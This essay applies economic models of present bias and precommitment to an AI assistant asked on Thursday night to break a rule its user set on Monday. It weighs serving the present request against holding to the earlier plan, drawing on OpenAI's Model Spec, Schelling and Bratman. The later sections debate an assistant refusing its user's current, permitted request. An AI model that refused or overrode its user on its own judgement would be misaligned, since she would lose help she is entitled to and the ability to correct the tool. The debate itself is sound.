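# Present bias, multiple selves and precommitment in AI assistance

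## Why plans and momentary wishes come apart

Present bias is the tendency to give the present extra weight over all later times, which leads people to reverse their own plans when the moment arrives. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in saving, eating, smoking and putting off work. It matters for AI assistants because an assistant can have a record of a user's plan when the same user asks for something that goes against it.

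Suppose a user tells her assistant on Monday not to help her watch series after 11 p.m. on weeknights, even if she asks. On Thursday at 11.30 p.m. she asks. If she still holds Monday's plan and is only giving in for the night, Thursday's request is a lapse. If she has learned something since Monday, or now cares about different things, she has changed her mind and the plan no longer applies.

The economist Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that a person can abandon a plan without having learned anything new. She may foresee her circumstances and desires perfectly, make the best plan she can, and still abandon it on the day, only because the day has come closer.

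### Three ways to discount a delay

A discount function gives the value today of a reward that arrives after a delay. Economists usually use the exponential function V = A × δ^D, where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay in days, and δ is a number slightly below 1. Each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. If a second reward arrives g days after the first, the value of the first divided by the value of the second is (A₁/A₂) × δ^(−g), which does not depend on D. Whichever reward ranks higher today will therefore rank higher on every later day too.

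Strotz proved that if the discount depends on how far off a date is, only an exponential curve guarantees that people will stick to their plans when they reconsider them. Someone who reconsiders a plan later applies the same curve, shifted forward in time. The old plan survives only if the shifted curve is a constant multiple of the original, which requires the curve to be exponential. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and saw no reason why people should be born discounting this way. Strotz guessed that most of us start out overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure then teach us to behave as if we discounted at a constant rate.

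In *Specious Reward*, the psychologist George Ainslie (1975) took up Strotz's observation that people change their preferences without learning anything new. He based a theory of impulsiveness on a curve in which a reward's value falls quickly at short delays and slowly at long ones. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, traces the curve's shape to laboratory work by Richard Herrnstein, whose subjects divided their choices between two sources of reward in proportion to the rate, size and immediacy of each. The standard formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of a reward of size A at delay D, and k measures impatience.

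Suppose k is 0.3 a day and someone chooses between 50 now and 100 in five days, then between the same two payments, each delayed by another ten days. For comparison, the table also includes someone who discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.85 a day.

| Curve | When the 50 arrives | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | now | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Hyperbolic | in ten days | 12.5 | 18.2 | 100 |
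| Exponential | now | 50 | 44.4 | 50 |
| Exponential | in ten days | 9.8 | 8.7 | 50 |

The exponential chooser is consistently impatient. The hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the 100 but drops the plan when the 50 is about 40 hours away, because the five extra days matter more as the 50 gets closer. They multiply the divisor by 2.5 when the 50 is available immediately, but by less than 1.4 when it is ten days away.

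Hyperbolic functions are awkward to use in economic models, so Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, offered a simpler substitute called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It gives successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every period after the present one, and discounting between those later periods is ordinary exponential discounting. Laibson borrowed the function from Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to describe how one generation values the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, coined the term "present-biased preferences" for the underlying trait, and set δ to 1 in their analysis so that β was the only source of discounting.

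The same simplification fits the Thursday request. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.6, the value Laibson used to draw an illustrative curve (measured values vary). Suppose the pleasure of watching the episode is worth 6 to the user that night, and the tiredness and bad morning that follow are worth −8. On Monday, both are in the future, so she values watching at 0.6 × 6 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.2. On Thursday, the pleasure is immediate but the tiredness is still a day away, so she values watching at 6 − 0.6 × 8 = +1.2. Her information and her estimates of the pleasure and tiredness are the same on both days.

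Any β below 0.75 produces the reversal, so the user need not be especially weak-willed. The switch is also sudden in this model. On Wednesday she still values Thursday's episode at −1.2, so if an assistant asked her that day whether she meant what she said, she would sincerely say yes.

In a longer project, these reversals can accumulate. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctoral student with β = 1/3 who can reach her degree by three routes, which take 12, 13 and 17 units of effort in total. She counts the effort of the next task in full and that of all later tasks at a third. She starts on the easiest route. After the first task she switches to the second route because its next task is small, and one task later she switches to the third for the same reason. She ends up spending 17 units of effort, although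 she sincerely intended to spend 12.

Ainslie thinks the β-δ model gets something important wrong about plans like the user's, which covers all weeknights. People seem to be more patient when they choose for a whole series at once. In an experiment Ainslie cites, by Kirby and Guastello, undergraduates chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of money. Far more of them took the larger sums when one decision settled five choices than when they expected to decide each time. Hyperbolic curves predict this because they have high tails, so distant rewards in a series still add up. In Ainslie's example, four rewards of 10, spaced ten time units apart, have a combined value of 2.15 on a hyperbola and 1.11 on an exponential curve, when both curves value the first reward at 1.

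With δ at 1, the simpler model gives a similar result. If Thursday's answer also settled the next two tempting nights, the user would weigh +1.2 against two future losses of 1.2 each and decline. Ainslie replies that people must learn to have a δ so close to 1, whereas the model assumes it. If he is right, some users could resist "eyes open", by treating each night as a test of the rule, and would not need an assistant to hold them to it. For other users, much depends on whether they anticipate Thursday's temptation.

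### Users who foresee the reversal and users who do not

A sophisticated person foresees her own reversals and may act to prevent them, while a naive person does not foresee them. Strotz described both possibilities, and O'Donoghue and Rabin later worked out how differently the two types behave when they have the same preferences.

On Monday, a naive version of the user expects to value Thursday's episode the same way when Thursday comes. She predicts that she will turn it down, so she sees no point in instructing her assistant. A sophisticated version predicts that the episode will be worth +1.2 to her on Thursday and that she will ask for it. Only sophisticated people therefore try to bind themselves, and we can tell from the words "even if she asks" that the user in this case has forecast her own message. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated,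 since they join Christmas savings clubs but also keep predicting that tomorrow they will find the willpower they lacked today.

Unlike the naive user, who would pay nothing, she would pay up to 1.2 on Monday to bind herself, because binding spares her an outcome she values that day at −1.2. If the bill came next week, she would agree to as much as 2, because she multiplies that payment by 0.6 too. She could instead leave the episode available and attach a fine to it. A fine due on Friday would have to exceed 2 to stop her, since at 2 the episode is worth 6 − 0.6 × (8 + 2) = 0 to her.

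Partial foresight can be worse than none. Suppose the user believes her β is 0.7 when it is really 0.6. She expects some temptation and sets a Friday fine of 1, which she thinks will be enough to stop her from watching the episode (6 − 0.7 × 9 = −0.3). But on Thursday, watching is worth 6 − 0.6 × 9 = +0.6 to her, so she watches and also pays a fine that she wouldn't have set if she had expected no temptation.

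Full foresight doesn't always help either when people have no way to bind themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a cinema that shows a mediocre film this Saturday, then a good one, a great one and finally the best, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Everyone in the example has β = 1/2 except a time-consistent person, who serves as the benchmark. In one version, each person must give up one of the four Saturdays to write a report. The time-consistent person skips the mediocre film. The naive person puts the report off every week, believing they will write it next Saturday, and misses the best film. The sophisticated person foresees this procrastination and writes the report in the second week.

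In the other version, each person has a coupon for a single film, and foresight leads to a worse choice. The naive person plans to wait for the best film but gives in and sees the great one in the third week. The sophisticated person expects that she would give in during the third week, and that she would therefore settle for the good film in the second, so she uses the coupon in the first week on the worst of the four. If she could commit herself in the first week to the great film or the best one, she would. Watching a series late at night resembles the coupon example more than the report example, because the pleasure comes first and the bad effects later. A user who knows her weakness and has no way to commit herself may well conclude that she will give in anyway, and so start the episode at eleven.

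A sophisticated person can sometimes improvise a commitment device. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulated two hyperbolic discounters who set out for a vegetarian café. The naive one took the shortest path, which ran past a doughnut shop, and went in. The sophisticated one kept to her plan by taking a longer route that avoided the shop.

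However, not everyone whose preferences look hyperbolic wants to be bound. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, a 2026 legal analysis, separates people who discount the future because of temptation from those who discount it because it is uncertain. It argues that people who recognise a temptation will value a way to bind themselves, those who recognise an uncertainty will prefer flexibility, and those who recognise neither will not pay for commitment or flexibility.

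Someone who does not know how likely a promised payment is to fall through can discount along exactly the hyperbola in the table, if her guesses about that risk have a suitable spread. But each day the offer survives, she learns that it is safer than she feared, and her curve flattens. After ten days her k has dropped from 0.3 to 0.075. The 100 in five days is now worth about 73 to her, against 50 in hand, so she waits, as she had planned. Her answers on the first day match those of the tempted chooser, but she never reverses her preference, and a device that bound her would only have stopped her from responding to news.

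### Ulysses and precommitment

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to shipwreck, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he heard the song and begged them to release him, they tightened the ropes, as he had told them to beforehand.

Strotz used lines from that story as the epigraph to the 1955 article and introduced the verb "precommit" to economics. Precommitment means restricting one's own later options, or making them less attractive, to keep a plan. A commitment device is any arrangement that does this, such as a locked account or a blocked website. A Ulysses contract is a commitment device in which a person instructs another party to hold them to a plan even if they later object. The user gave her assistant an instruction of this kind on Monday.

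Strotz, for example, chose to receive a salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, giving up the interest that earlier payment would have earned. People who cannot bind themselves can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means discarding every plan they know they will break and choosing the best of the rest. For the user, this might mean allowing herself one episode on Thursdays and being strict on the other nights. Strotz was puzzled that people do not precommit more often, and suggested that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep options open as well as to close them off.

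Besides the formula, Laibson identified commitment devices where few people had looked for them, in illiquid assets such as houses and pensions. These assets yield a good deal over the years but very little to an owner who wants the money tonight. By Laibson's count, more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid. In the model, the owner has to start a sale one period before the cash arrives. Even that short delay gives some protection, because an owner who is impatient today cannot spend the money today.

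The same trick would work on Thursday if the assistant accepted a request to lift the ban but applied the change only from the following night. At 11.30 p.m. the user would then be deciding about Friday's episode, which she values at −1.2, so she would have no reason to go ahead with the request. The delay leaves her free to revise the plan, but not for immediate gain. However, it would also stop her from lifting the ban that night when she had a good reason to do so.

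### What an assistant adds to a locked drawer

People have long used objects and software to hold themselves to their resolutions. *SwitchTube* (2026), which describes a prototype for managing video use, counts hundreds of digital self-control tools. In its explanation of many of them, the present self does not trust the future self, so it delegates a goal to a tool that enforces it. Stricter tools generally cut screen time more, and *SwitchTube* notes that users expect them to.

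A website blocker can't distinguish between useful and distracting visits to the same site. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eleven computer users, one of whom described switching off a blocker to study English on YouTube and then drifting into other videos. Choi and colleagues built an assistant that takes the user's purpose into account. The user types an intention, and the assistant asks up to two clarifying questions. A language model then compares the screen with the stated intention every two seconds, and the assistant sends a polite notice when they don't match.

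In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task an estimated 10.4 per cent of the time with this assistant and 16.6 per cent with a simple reminder. A language model made those estimates, so they depend partly on the same kind of judgement the assistant makes, but participants also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44 against 4.23). The assistant never blocked anything. The people interviewed had asked for notices they could dismiss, although there is evidence that stricter tools cut more screen time.

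Unlike the drawer, an AI assistant can remember, converse and act for the user. On Thursday it still has what she said on Monday, along with any reasons she gave. On Monday it can ask what should happen if she is ill or the next day is a holiday. In the Thursday case, it would find and start the episode for her, so refusing only withdraws its help. She can still use the streaming app herself unless she has also given the assistant control of the device, which makes the assistant a weaker bond than the mast.

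A user can also renegotiate every night with an assistant that responds to persuasion. Laibson left forced-savings contracts out of the model partly because tomorrow's self can renegotiate them, and partly because American courts will generally not enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's actual loss. The user may tell the assistant at 11.30 p.m. that her morning meeting has moved to the afternoon. This may be an excuse, but it may also be true, and if it is, an assistant that can take the change into account serves her better than a drawer would.

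The assistant may also have its own preference between sooner and later rewards. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave several language models choices between the two and measured how far present-oriented and future-oriented prompts shifted the answers. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation were future-oriented when they decided as an AI. Such a model might favour the plan a user made on Monday before the user has given any reason for wanting something else on Thursday.

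### Four answers to the Thursday request

None of the three formulas settles whose valuation should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer a long-run perspective, under which all future moments count equally and the episode is worth 6 − 8 = −2, but they concede that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences conflict over time. Strotz was more doubtful, and asked at which date a person is sovereign if they set up an irrevocable trust and later try to revoke it.

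The assistant faces a version of that question at 11.30 p.m. and could answer it in four ways. It could serve the present request, because the user who is asking now is the one with the authority to decide. It could hold to the earlier plan, because she made it with a clear head and for exactly this situation. It could draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, treat Monday's user and Thursday's as partly distinct selves, and weigh their claims against each other. Or it could keep to the plan until she revises it and gives a reason other than wanting the episode.

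## The view that an assistant should serve the present request

On this view, the assistant starts the episode at 11.30 p.m. It may first remind the user of what she told it on Monday, but if she still wants to watch, it does as she asks. Someone who holds this view need not think that watching is wise, only that the user decides, when she asks, what the assistant does for her. There are four separate arguments for this view.

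### Consent that the user can withdraw

On Monday, the user gave the assistant permission to refuse her, but people can normally withdraw such permission. Suppose a patient tells her dentist to carry on however much she complains. If she says "stop" halfway through and clearly means it, a decent dentist stops. Her earlier instruction helps the dentist interpret a groan, but it doesn't entitle the dentist to continue against her will. The user's request on Thursday withdraws her permission in the same way.

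Promises to other people are harder to take back, because the other person may have relied on them. Even so, Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that legal theorists have been too optimistic about the benefits of binding commitments. The usual theory is that the power to bind ourselves makes us more autonomous, because it lets us decide what we owe to others. Bagchi accepts that this power is valuable, but points out that people keep thinking after they make a promise. They may reject the value it was based on, or weigh the same reasons differently. Bagchi calls this capacity "persistent agency". A binding commitment enforces a person's older values at the expense of her updated ones.

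Bagchi applies this differently to promises and contract law. In private life, some people care most about stability and others about growth, and each person can decide how much to promise. Contract law has to serve both. If a liberal state enforced promises for their own sake, it would favour people who value stability. Bagchi concludes that contract law needs some other justification, and that in several respects American law is already more lenient than the morality of promising. American law still doesn't let people impose losses on others just because they are fickle.

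A company that sets one rule for all its users is in a similar position to the state, and an assistant loses nothing when a user releases it from an instruction. Bagchi's reasoning therefore implies that a company should not make its users' plans binding by default. It is a weaker argument against honouring Monday's instruction, because Bagchi thinks individuals may choose stability for themselves, as this user did.

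The comparison with the dentist is also limited, because the dentist is doing something to the patient, whereas an assistant that won't start an episode is only declining to help. Withdrawing consent obliges others to stop what they are doing, but it doesn't usually oblige them to do something else. The argument is much stronger if the user has given the assistant control of her television and it has locked the streaming app, because then it is keeping her out.

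### What the user knows on Thursday

On Monday, the user had to guess what Thursday night would be like. By 11.30 p.m. on Thursday, she knows how tired she is and when she has to get up. The earlier example, with 6 units of pleasure, 8 of tiredness and a β of 0.6, shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose her Friday morning turns out to be free with probability p, in which case the tiredness counts for only 3 units.

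If nothing stops her, she will watch on either kind of night. Judged from Monday, an absolute ban leaves her 1.2 better off when the morning is busy and 0.6 × (6 − 3) = 1.8 worse off when it is free. The ban is therefore worth having only if 1.2 × (1 − p) is greater than 1.8 × p, which means p must be below 0.4. A user whose mornings are free more often than that should not want an absolute ban, even by her Monday standards.

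She could make an exception for free mornings, which the assistant could check in her calendar. But a calendar doesn't record every good reason for changing a plan. Bagchi notes that a change of mind often looks sudden to other people, who see the new behaviour but not the reasons that have been building up. Bagchi also suggests that an apparent failure of willpower probably reflects some ambivalence about the original commitment.

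The legal philosopher Dori Kimel gives changes of mind less weight than Bagchi does. Kimel thinks autonomy is valuable because it gives people control over what is lasting and significant in their lives, and associates changing one's mind with what is spontaneous and trivial. Bagchi replies that this view makes a doubtful assumption about which decisions people tend to revise, and that it overlooks the value of being able to change one's mind at all.

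Still, Bagchi is mainly concerned with people who come to reject a life plan or a relationship, and it would be a stretch to say that someone who wants another episode has revised her values. A present-biased user can make the same request without having learned anything since Monday. Her better knowledge supports the Thursday request only if something relevant has changed, and the assistant often can't tell whether it has. Someone who thinks the assistant should defer to her anyway can say that she is in a better position to know whether it has.

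### Whether either wish is the real one

The economist Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that inconsistent choices don't have to involve a mistake. His argument counts against treating the user's wish on Monday as her real one and her wish on Thursday as a lapse. She would be making a mistake if she believed the episode lasted twenty minutes when it lasted an hour. But in the basic example she has her facts right on both days and hasn't reasoned badly. On Monday she wanted an early night on Thursday, and now that Thursday has come she wants to watch the episode, but logic doesn't require her to keep wanting the same thing.

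Many behavioural economists try to measure a person's welfare by working out what she would choose if she made no errors. Sugden rejects this method and looks at people's opportunities instead. In his view, it is good for a person to be able to get whatever she turns out to want and is willing to pay for, whether or not her wants are consistent. *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), an earlier article of his, describes a responsible person as someone who treats her past, present and future actions as her own, even when they are not what she now wants them to be.

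If the user is responsible in this sense, she may wake on Friday wishing she had gone to bed and still regard the late night as her own doing. On Monday, she can hope she will skip the episode while accepting that the choice on Thursday will be hers. She would have no complaint against an assistant that did what she asked each time.

An uncomfortable consequence of Sugden's view is that other people can make money from inconsistent wishes. The user would pay up to 1.2 on Monday to have the ban put in place, and up to 1.2 on Thursday to have it lifted. A seller could collect both payments, leaving her poorer but otherwise in the same position as if there had been no ban. Sugden can reply that the user made both payments freely and that competition between sellers should keep such charges low. This reply is less reassuring if one company runs the assistant and knows her habits.

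In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue more narrowly that a conflict between someone's patient and impatient choices doesn't show which choice is the error. They think economists who call the impatient choice "biased" have assumed, without proving it, that the patient one is correct. One could equally say that on Monday the user was biased against Thursday's pleasure. Whitman had earlier compared the problem to a dispute between neighbours, in which each side's gain is the other's loss. Here, the ban protects the user on Friday but harms her on Thursday by keeping her from watching the episode.

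The example supports them, because there are at least two ways to make the user consistent, and they lead her to different choices about the episode. If β is raised to 1, the episode is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to her on every day up to Thursday, so she plans not to watch it and keeps to the plan. Alternatively, she could discount every day of delay by the same factor of 0.6. Then the episode is still worth 1.2 to her on Thursday, and on Monday, three days earlier, it is worth 0.6³ × 1.2, or about 0.26. Both values are positive, so she plans to watch it and does.

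The second version would find much of life difficult, though. Someone who multiplies a reward's value by 0.6 for each day of delay values a reward a week away at less than 3 per cent of its full worth, so she would hardly ever save or study. That is a good reason to prefer the patient version, but it depends on what people want their lives to be like and can't be derived from the inconsistency alone, so it doesn't refute Rizzo and Whitman.

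Their argument is most useful against an outsider who wants to overrule the user in the name of rationality. But in this case, the user herself decided on Monday that the Thursday request would be a mistake. The assistant has two sincere statements from the same person. Sugden and Rizzo and Whitman have removed a reason for ranking the later one lower, but they have not shown that it is better.

### The danger of a tool that refuses its user

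The fourth argument would apply even if Monday's plan were wiser. If an earlier instruction can override a later one, a user can tell her assistant to keep going even if she later tells it to stop. An assistant that obeyed the first instruction would be dangerous when it had misunderstood the task or the task had started to go wrong. The user needs to be able to correct it at that moment, whatever she told it beforehand.

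Mistakes about the plan would also be harder to correct. The assistant might have saved a remark about one tiring week as a permanent rule, or someone else might have typed the instruction while the user was out of the room. The user can correct either mistake with one sentence if the assistant follows her latest request, but if it follows the plan, her objection looks just like the temptation it is supposed to resist. An intruder with five minutes' access to her account could lock her out of her own assistant.

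A designer could avoid the worst of this by having the assistant always obey an instruction to stop, but letting an earlier plan prevent it from starting something. The assistant could then refuse the episode without resisting anyone's attempt to shut it down. However, refusing to start something can also do harm. Suppose a user who spends too much on taxis has told her assistant never to book one after midnight, and one night she is stranded somewhere she feels unsafe. She could write an exception, but she would have to think of it in advance.

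### OpenAI's rule for successive instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. When two messages have the same rank, the later one supersedes the earlier one if it contradicts or overrides it, or makes it irrelevant. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a previous version, sums up the order within a rank as explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later over earlier.

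OpenAI has since revised the document, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated "chain of command", OpenAI's name for the ranking. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

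The user gave both instructions explicitly, so the later one wins and the assistant starts the episode. This makes "refuse me later, even if I ask" a peculiar instruction, because a refusal is needed only when she asks for an episode, and that request supersedes the instruction. It can still stop the assistant from suggesting or automatically playing an episode after eleven, but it can't make the assistant refuse her, which is what she wanted.

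Her plan may still hold after that night. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under the current version of the Model Spec, the model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. If she asks only for Thursday's episode, the ban should still apply on the next weeknight, though the assistant will set it aside again if she asks. Cornelißen also reports that preferences inferred from context can never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If the assistant had only guessed from her habits that she wanted early nights, Thursday's request would override that guess even more easily.

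OpenAI's general reason for this approach is that people should direct the model themselves. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool, as far as was safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be ruling on moral questions on a very broad scale. This resembles Bagchi's worry about a state that enforces one ideal of character. But a user who asks her assistant to refuse her later is also customising it, so autonomy and customisation don't clearly favour Thursday.

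The October 2026 version comes closer to addressing present bias. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider more than what the user seems to want immediately. The user might regret sending an angry email, for example, or see on reflection that a harder choice serves her "deeper commitments". The model can raise such points and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

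OpenAI's warning against guessing what people "really" want doesn't quite fit the Thursday case, because the user told the assistant on Monday that she would prefer an early night. The rule that later messages take priority overrides her Monday decision, but the warning gives that rule no extra support here.

On the most natural reading of the current version, the assistant should mention Monday's instruction, ask whether she still wants the episode, and start it if she says yes. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check when it expects someone might not endorse a request on reflection. If she opens with "I know what I told you on Monday", the assistant has little left to check. The models may not always do this, since OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow the document.

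The ranking does leave her one way to bind herself. Developers' instructions outrank users', so she could sign up for a bedtime app whose developer has told the model never to start a programme after eleven. Her request on Thursday would not override that instruction. She could also build a simple version herself and write the ban as its developer, but she could then get up on Thursday night and delete it, so the ban would protect her mainly because deleting it takes effort.

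### What the rule takes away

The hardest objection to serving the present request is that users can then never bind themselves through an assistant. The user foresaw her temptation and freely chose a way to deal with it. A rule meant to respect her choices overrides that one, and by her own reckoning on Monday, this leaves her worse off by 1.2 on every ordinary Thursday when she gives in. The view also seems to undermine itself, because the instruction to refuse her was the present request on Monday.

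The best reply starts from the fact that any rule will deny her something she has freely chosen. Following Monday's instruction stops her from choosing the episode on Thursday, and following Thursday's request means she could not bind herself on Monday. Respect for her free choices can't settle which to follow unless one already has more authority, as Monday's would if the philosopher Michael Bratman is right that plans have some authority of their own. If neither does, a defender can still point to the practical difference that on Thursday the user is there to answer questions and say what has changed.

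The reply also depends on her having other ways to bind herself, such as giving the remote control to a housemate or using a blocking program. A friend who declined to police her bedtime would not be taking away her freedom, and a company can decline that job for its assistant too. But the assistant has to be honest with her on Monday that it will remind her on Thursday and give way if she insists. If it agrees to refuse instead, she may rely on that promise and skip the blocking program, which would leave her worse off than if it had promised nothing.

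Sugden doubts that people want to restrict themselves as often as economists of self-control suppose. If he is right, few users would miss the option to do so. Those who did would find the reply less convincing as they let an assistant manage more of their lives, because a blocking program is little use if the assistant can switch it off when asked. The harm may also be much worse than a bad night's sleep. If a gambler tells her assistant not to move her savings, then asks it to at two in the morning and it complies, she may have no savings left by the time she changes her mind again.

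## The view that an assistant should hold to the earlier plan

An assistant that holds to the earlier plan refuses to start the episode at 11.30 p.m., even if the user insists. People who favour this policy can accept that later wishes sometimes outrank earlier ones. If she said on Monday that she would want pasta on Thursday, but on Thursday asks for soup, the assistant should order soup. The episode is different because she foresaw the request and told the assistant to turn it down.

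*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes two ways of booking a hotel room. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film usually makes sure the room has a television. If he would rather not give in to that wish, he asks for a room without one, and Schelling would even have paid extra to have the set disconnected. An assistant that always follows the latest request is useful only to the traveller who wants the television.

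### A contest between two selves

Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, gave the name "egonomics" to the art of managing oneself as one might manage somebody else. He described people who want both clean lungs and tobacco as behaving like two people in a contest for control. The "straight" one may be in command most of the time, but the wayward one needs only a few moments in charge to spoil the plan. The user may want early nights for 23 hours of the day but ask for the episode in the other hour. If the assistant obeys whichever self is in charge when the request comes, the wayward self will win every time.

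*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1977) models this contest on the relationship between an employer and a worker. The model splits a person into a far-sighted "planner" and a "doer" who cares only about current pleasure. The planner tries to maximise the doer's total enjoyment over time. In the Nobel lecture that Chicago Booth published, Thaler traces the idea to a dinner party at which he took away a bowl of cashews and his guests thanked him.

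In the user's case, the planner's total is 6 − 8 = −2, so the planner is against the episode. On Monday the user agrees with the planner, which is a reason to prefer Monday's judgement regardless of whether it came first. She judges Thursday fairly because it is still three days away, not because she is wiser on Mondays. An episode at 11.30 that same night would tempt her just as much. Rizzo and Whitman would object that the planner's total already assumes that every moment should count equally.

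Jon Elster, whose book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is about people who bind themselves, proposed another way to choose between the selves. According to Schelling, Elster noted that one self typically plans ahead and arranges to restrain the other, which thinks only about the current episode. Elster took this difference as a basis for deciding which self is authentic. By that test, the assistant should side with Monday's self. But skill at planning is poor evidence of good judgement, since someone can organise her life efficiently around a foolish diet.

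### Which self deserves the help

Schelling thought that most everyday cases were easy. If a friend who is trying to quit begs for a cigarette, or a drunk guest asks for his car keys, we feel obliged to the person who will want an explanation tomorrow. Schelling also imagined a patient who is allergic to anaesthetics and signs a request, before witnesses, that the surgeons carry on however fiercely he later tells them to stop. Schelling expected them to carry on. (Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements for their treatment.)

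This case helps answer the example of the dentist who stops when the patient says "stop". The surgical patient foresaw exactly what he would say and why, and an interrupted operation could do him serious harm. If his surgeons may continue operating, it seems odd to forbid an assistant from withholding a television programme. But the patient has far more to gain from the operation than the user has from an early night, which makes it easier to justify overriding him.

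Other cases made Schelling less sure. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) mentions people who starve themselves out of vanity and occasionally give up and enjoy a good meal with friends. He adds that many of us have tried to rescue someone from a regime we thought was stifling them. In the 1982 lectures he noticed that he was biased, because he wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so nobody spoke for the self that wanted to stay in bed. People who write rules for AI assistants presumably share this bias, since they also write during the day.

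In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" Schelling came to think that searching for the authentic self might be a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. He admitted that in the hard cases he was simply taking sides.

He was also unsure whether anyone should be able to make such a promise binding. American law would not let him commit himself to a weight-loss resort that could hold him until he was thin. He saw this as a gap in the law, since people can bind themselves to others but not to their own resolutions. Yet he worried that the wrong self might make the commitment first, or that other people might press someone into "voluntary" self-denial. He thought the dangers were smallest when the government did not have to enforce the commitment. An assistant can decline to play an episode without government enforcement.

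In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster says he changed his mind about constitutions, which he had once seen as a way for a society to bind itself. A friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and pointed out that Ulysses restricted others too, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. The user's instruction restricts only her, but if she gave the same instruction to an assistant that her whole household uses, she would be setting a bedtime for her partner as well.

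### Bratman's argument from self-governance

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans some authority without dividing the person into two selves. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he starts from the fact that people have limited time and knowledge, so they settle some questions early and build on the answers. Once the user has decided to be asleep by midnight on weeknights, she can agree to an early meeting on Friday.

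On Bratman's account, a person governs herself at a given moment if a coherent view of what matters to her guides what she does. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each stage, and her intentions at the different stages must also fit together. Bratman compares this to several people acting jointly, except that the person is cooperating with herself at different times. On Monday, the user intends to go to bed early on Thursday, and she expects to do so because she will still intend to. On Thursday, she goes to bed early to carry out that decision.

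Temptation is a problem for this account. Bratman's example is a person who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party, although she knows that by the evening she will think it better to drink more. If she stops at one glass, she acts against her judgement at the time, so she doesn't seem to be governing herself at that moment. If she drinks more, she abandons her plan. Yet most people would call resisting the second glass a good example of self-government.

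Bratman explains this by supposing that people value governing their lives over time for its own sake. At the party, this concern gives her a reason to stop at one glass. If it matters enough to her, she comes to favour stopping overall, so stopping no longer goes against her judgement. If other things matter more to her that evening, she drops the plan.

As it stands, the argument would also support absurd plans. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone can earn a large reward by deciding to drink a toxin that will make them very ill. They receive the reward before they are due to drink, and keep it whether they drink or not. A concern for carrying out one's plans would favour drinking the toxin anyway, which seems wrong.

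Bratman therefore brings in the regret a person expects to feel. At the moment of choice, she considers how she will feel at the end of the plan about having followed it. The party guest expects to be content if she stops at one glass and sorry if she doesn't. The person with the toxin expects to be sorry about drinking it. The concern for self-governance supports following a plan only when doing so fits these later attitudes. The later self must also judge the choice by the facts as she understood them when she made it.

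At 11.30 p.m. on Thursday, the user looks ahead to Friday. If she expects a busy morning, going to bed means giving up 6 to avoid losing 8 to tiredness. She can expect to be glad she went, so the plan gives her a reason to go to bed. If she already knows that her morning is free, she would lose only 3 to tiredness. She can then expect to regret giving up 6 to save 3, so the plan no longer gives her a reason to go to bed that night. If she finds out only on Friday that her meeting is off, the plan still gave her a reason on Thursday.

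Bratman considers how the user will feel on Friday because a plan to resist temptation normally extends past the temptation. But a rule for all weeknights has no obvious end. The user might be glad every Friday that she kept to it and still regret, ten years later, how few late nights she had. The assistant could ask her on Monday how long the rule should last and when she wants to look back on it.

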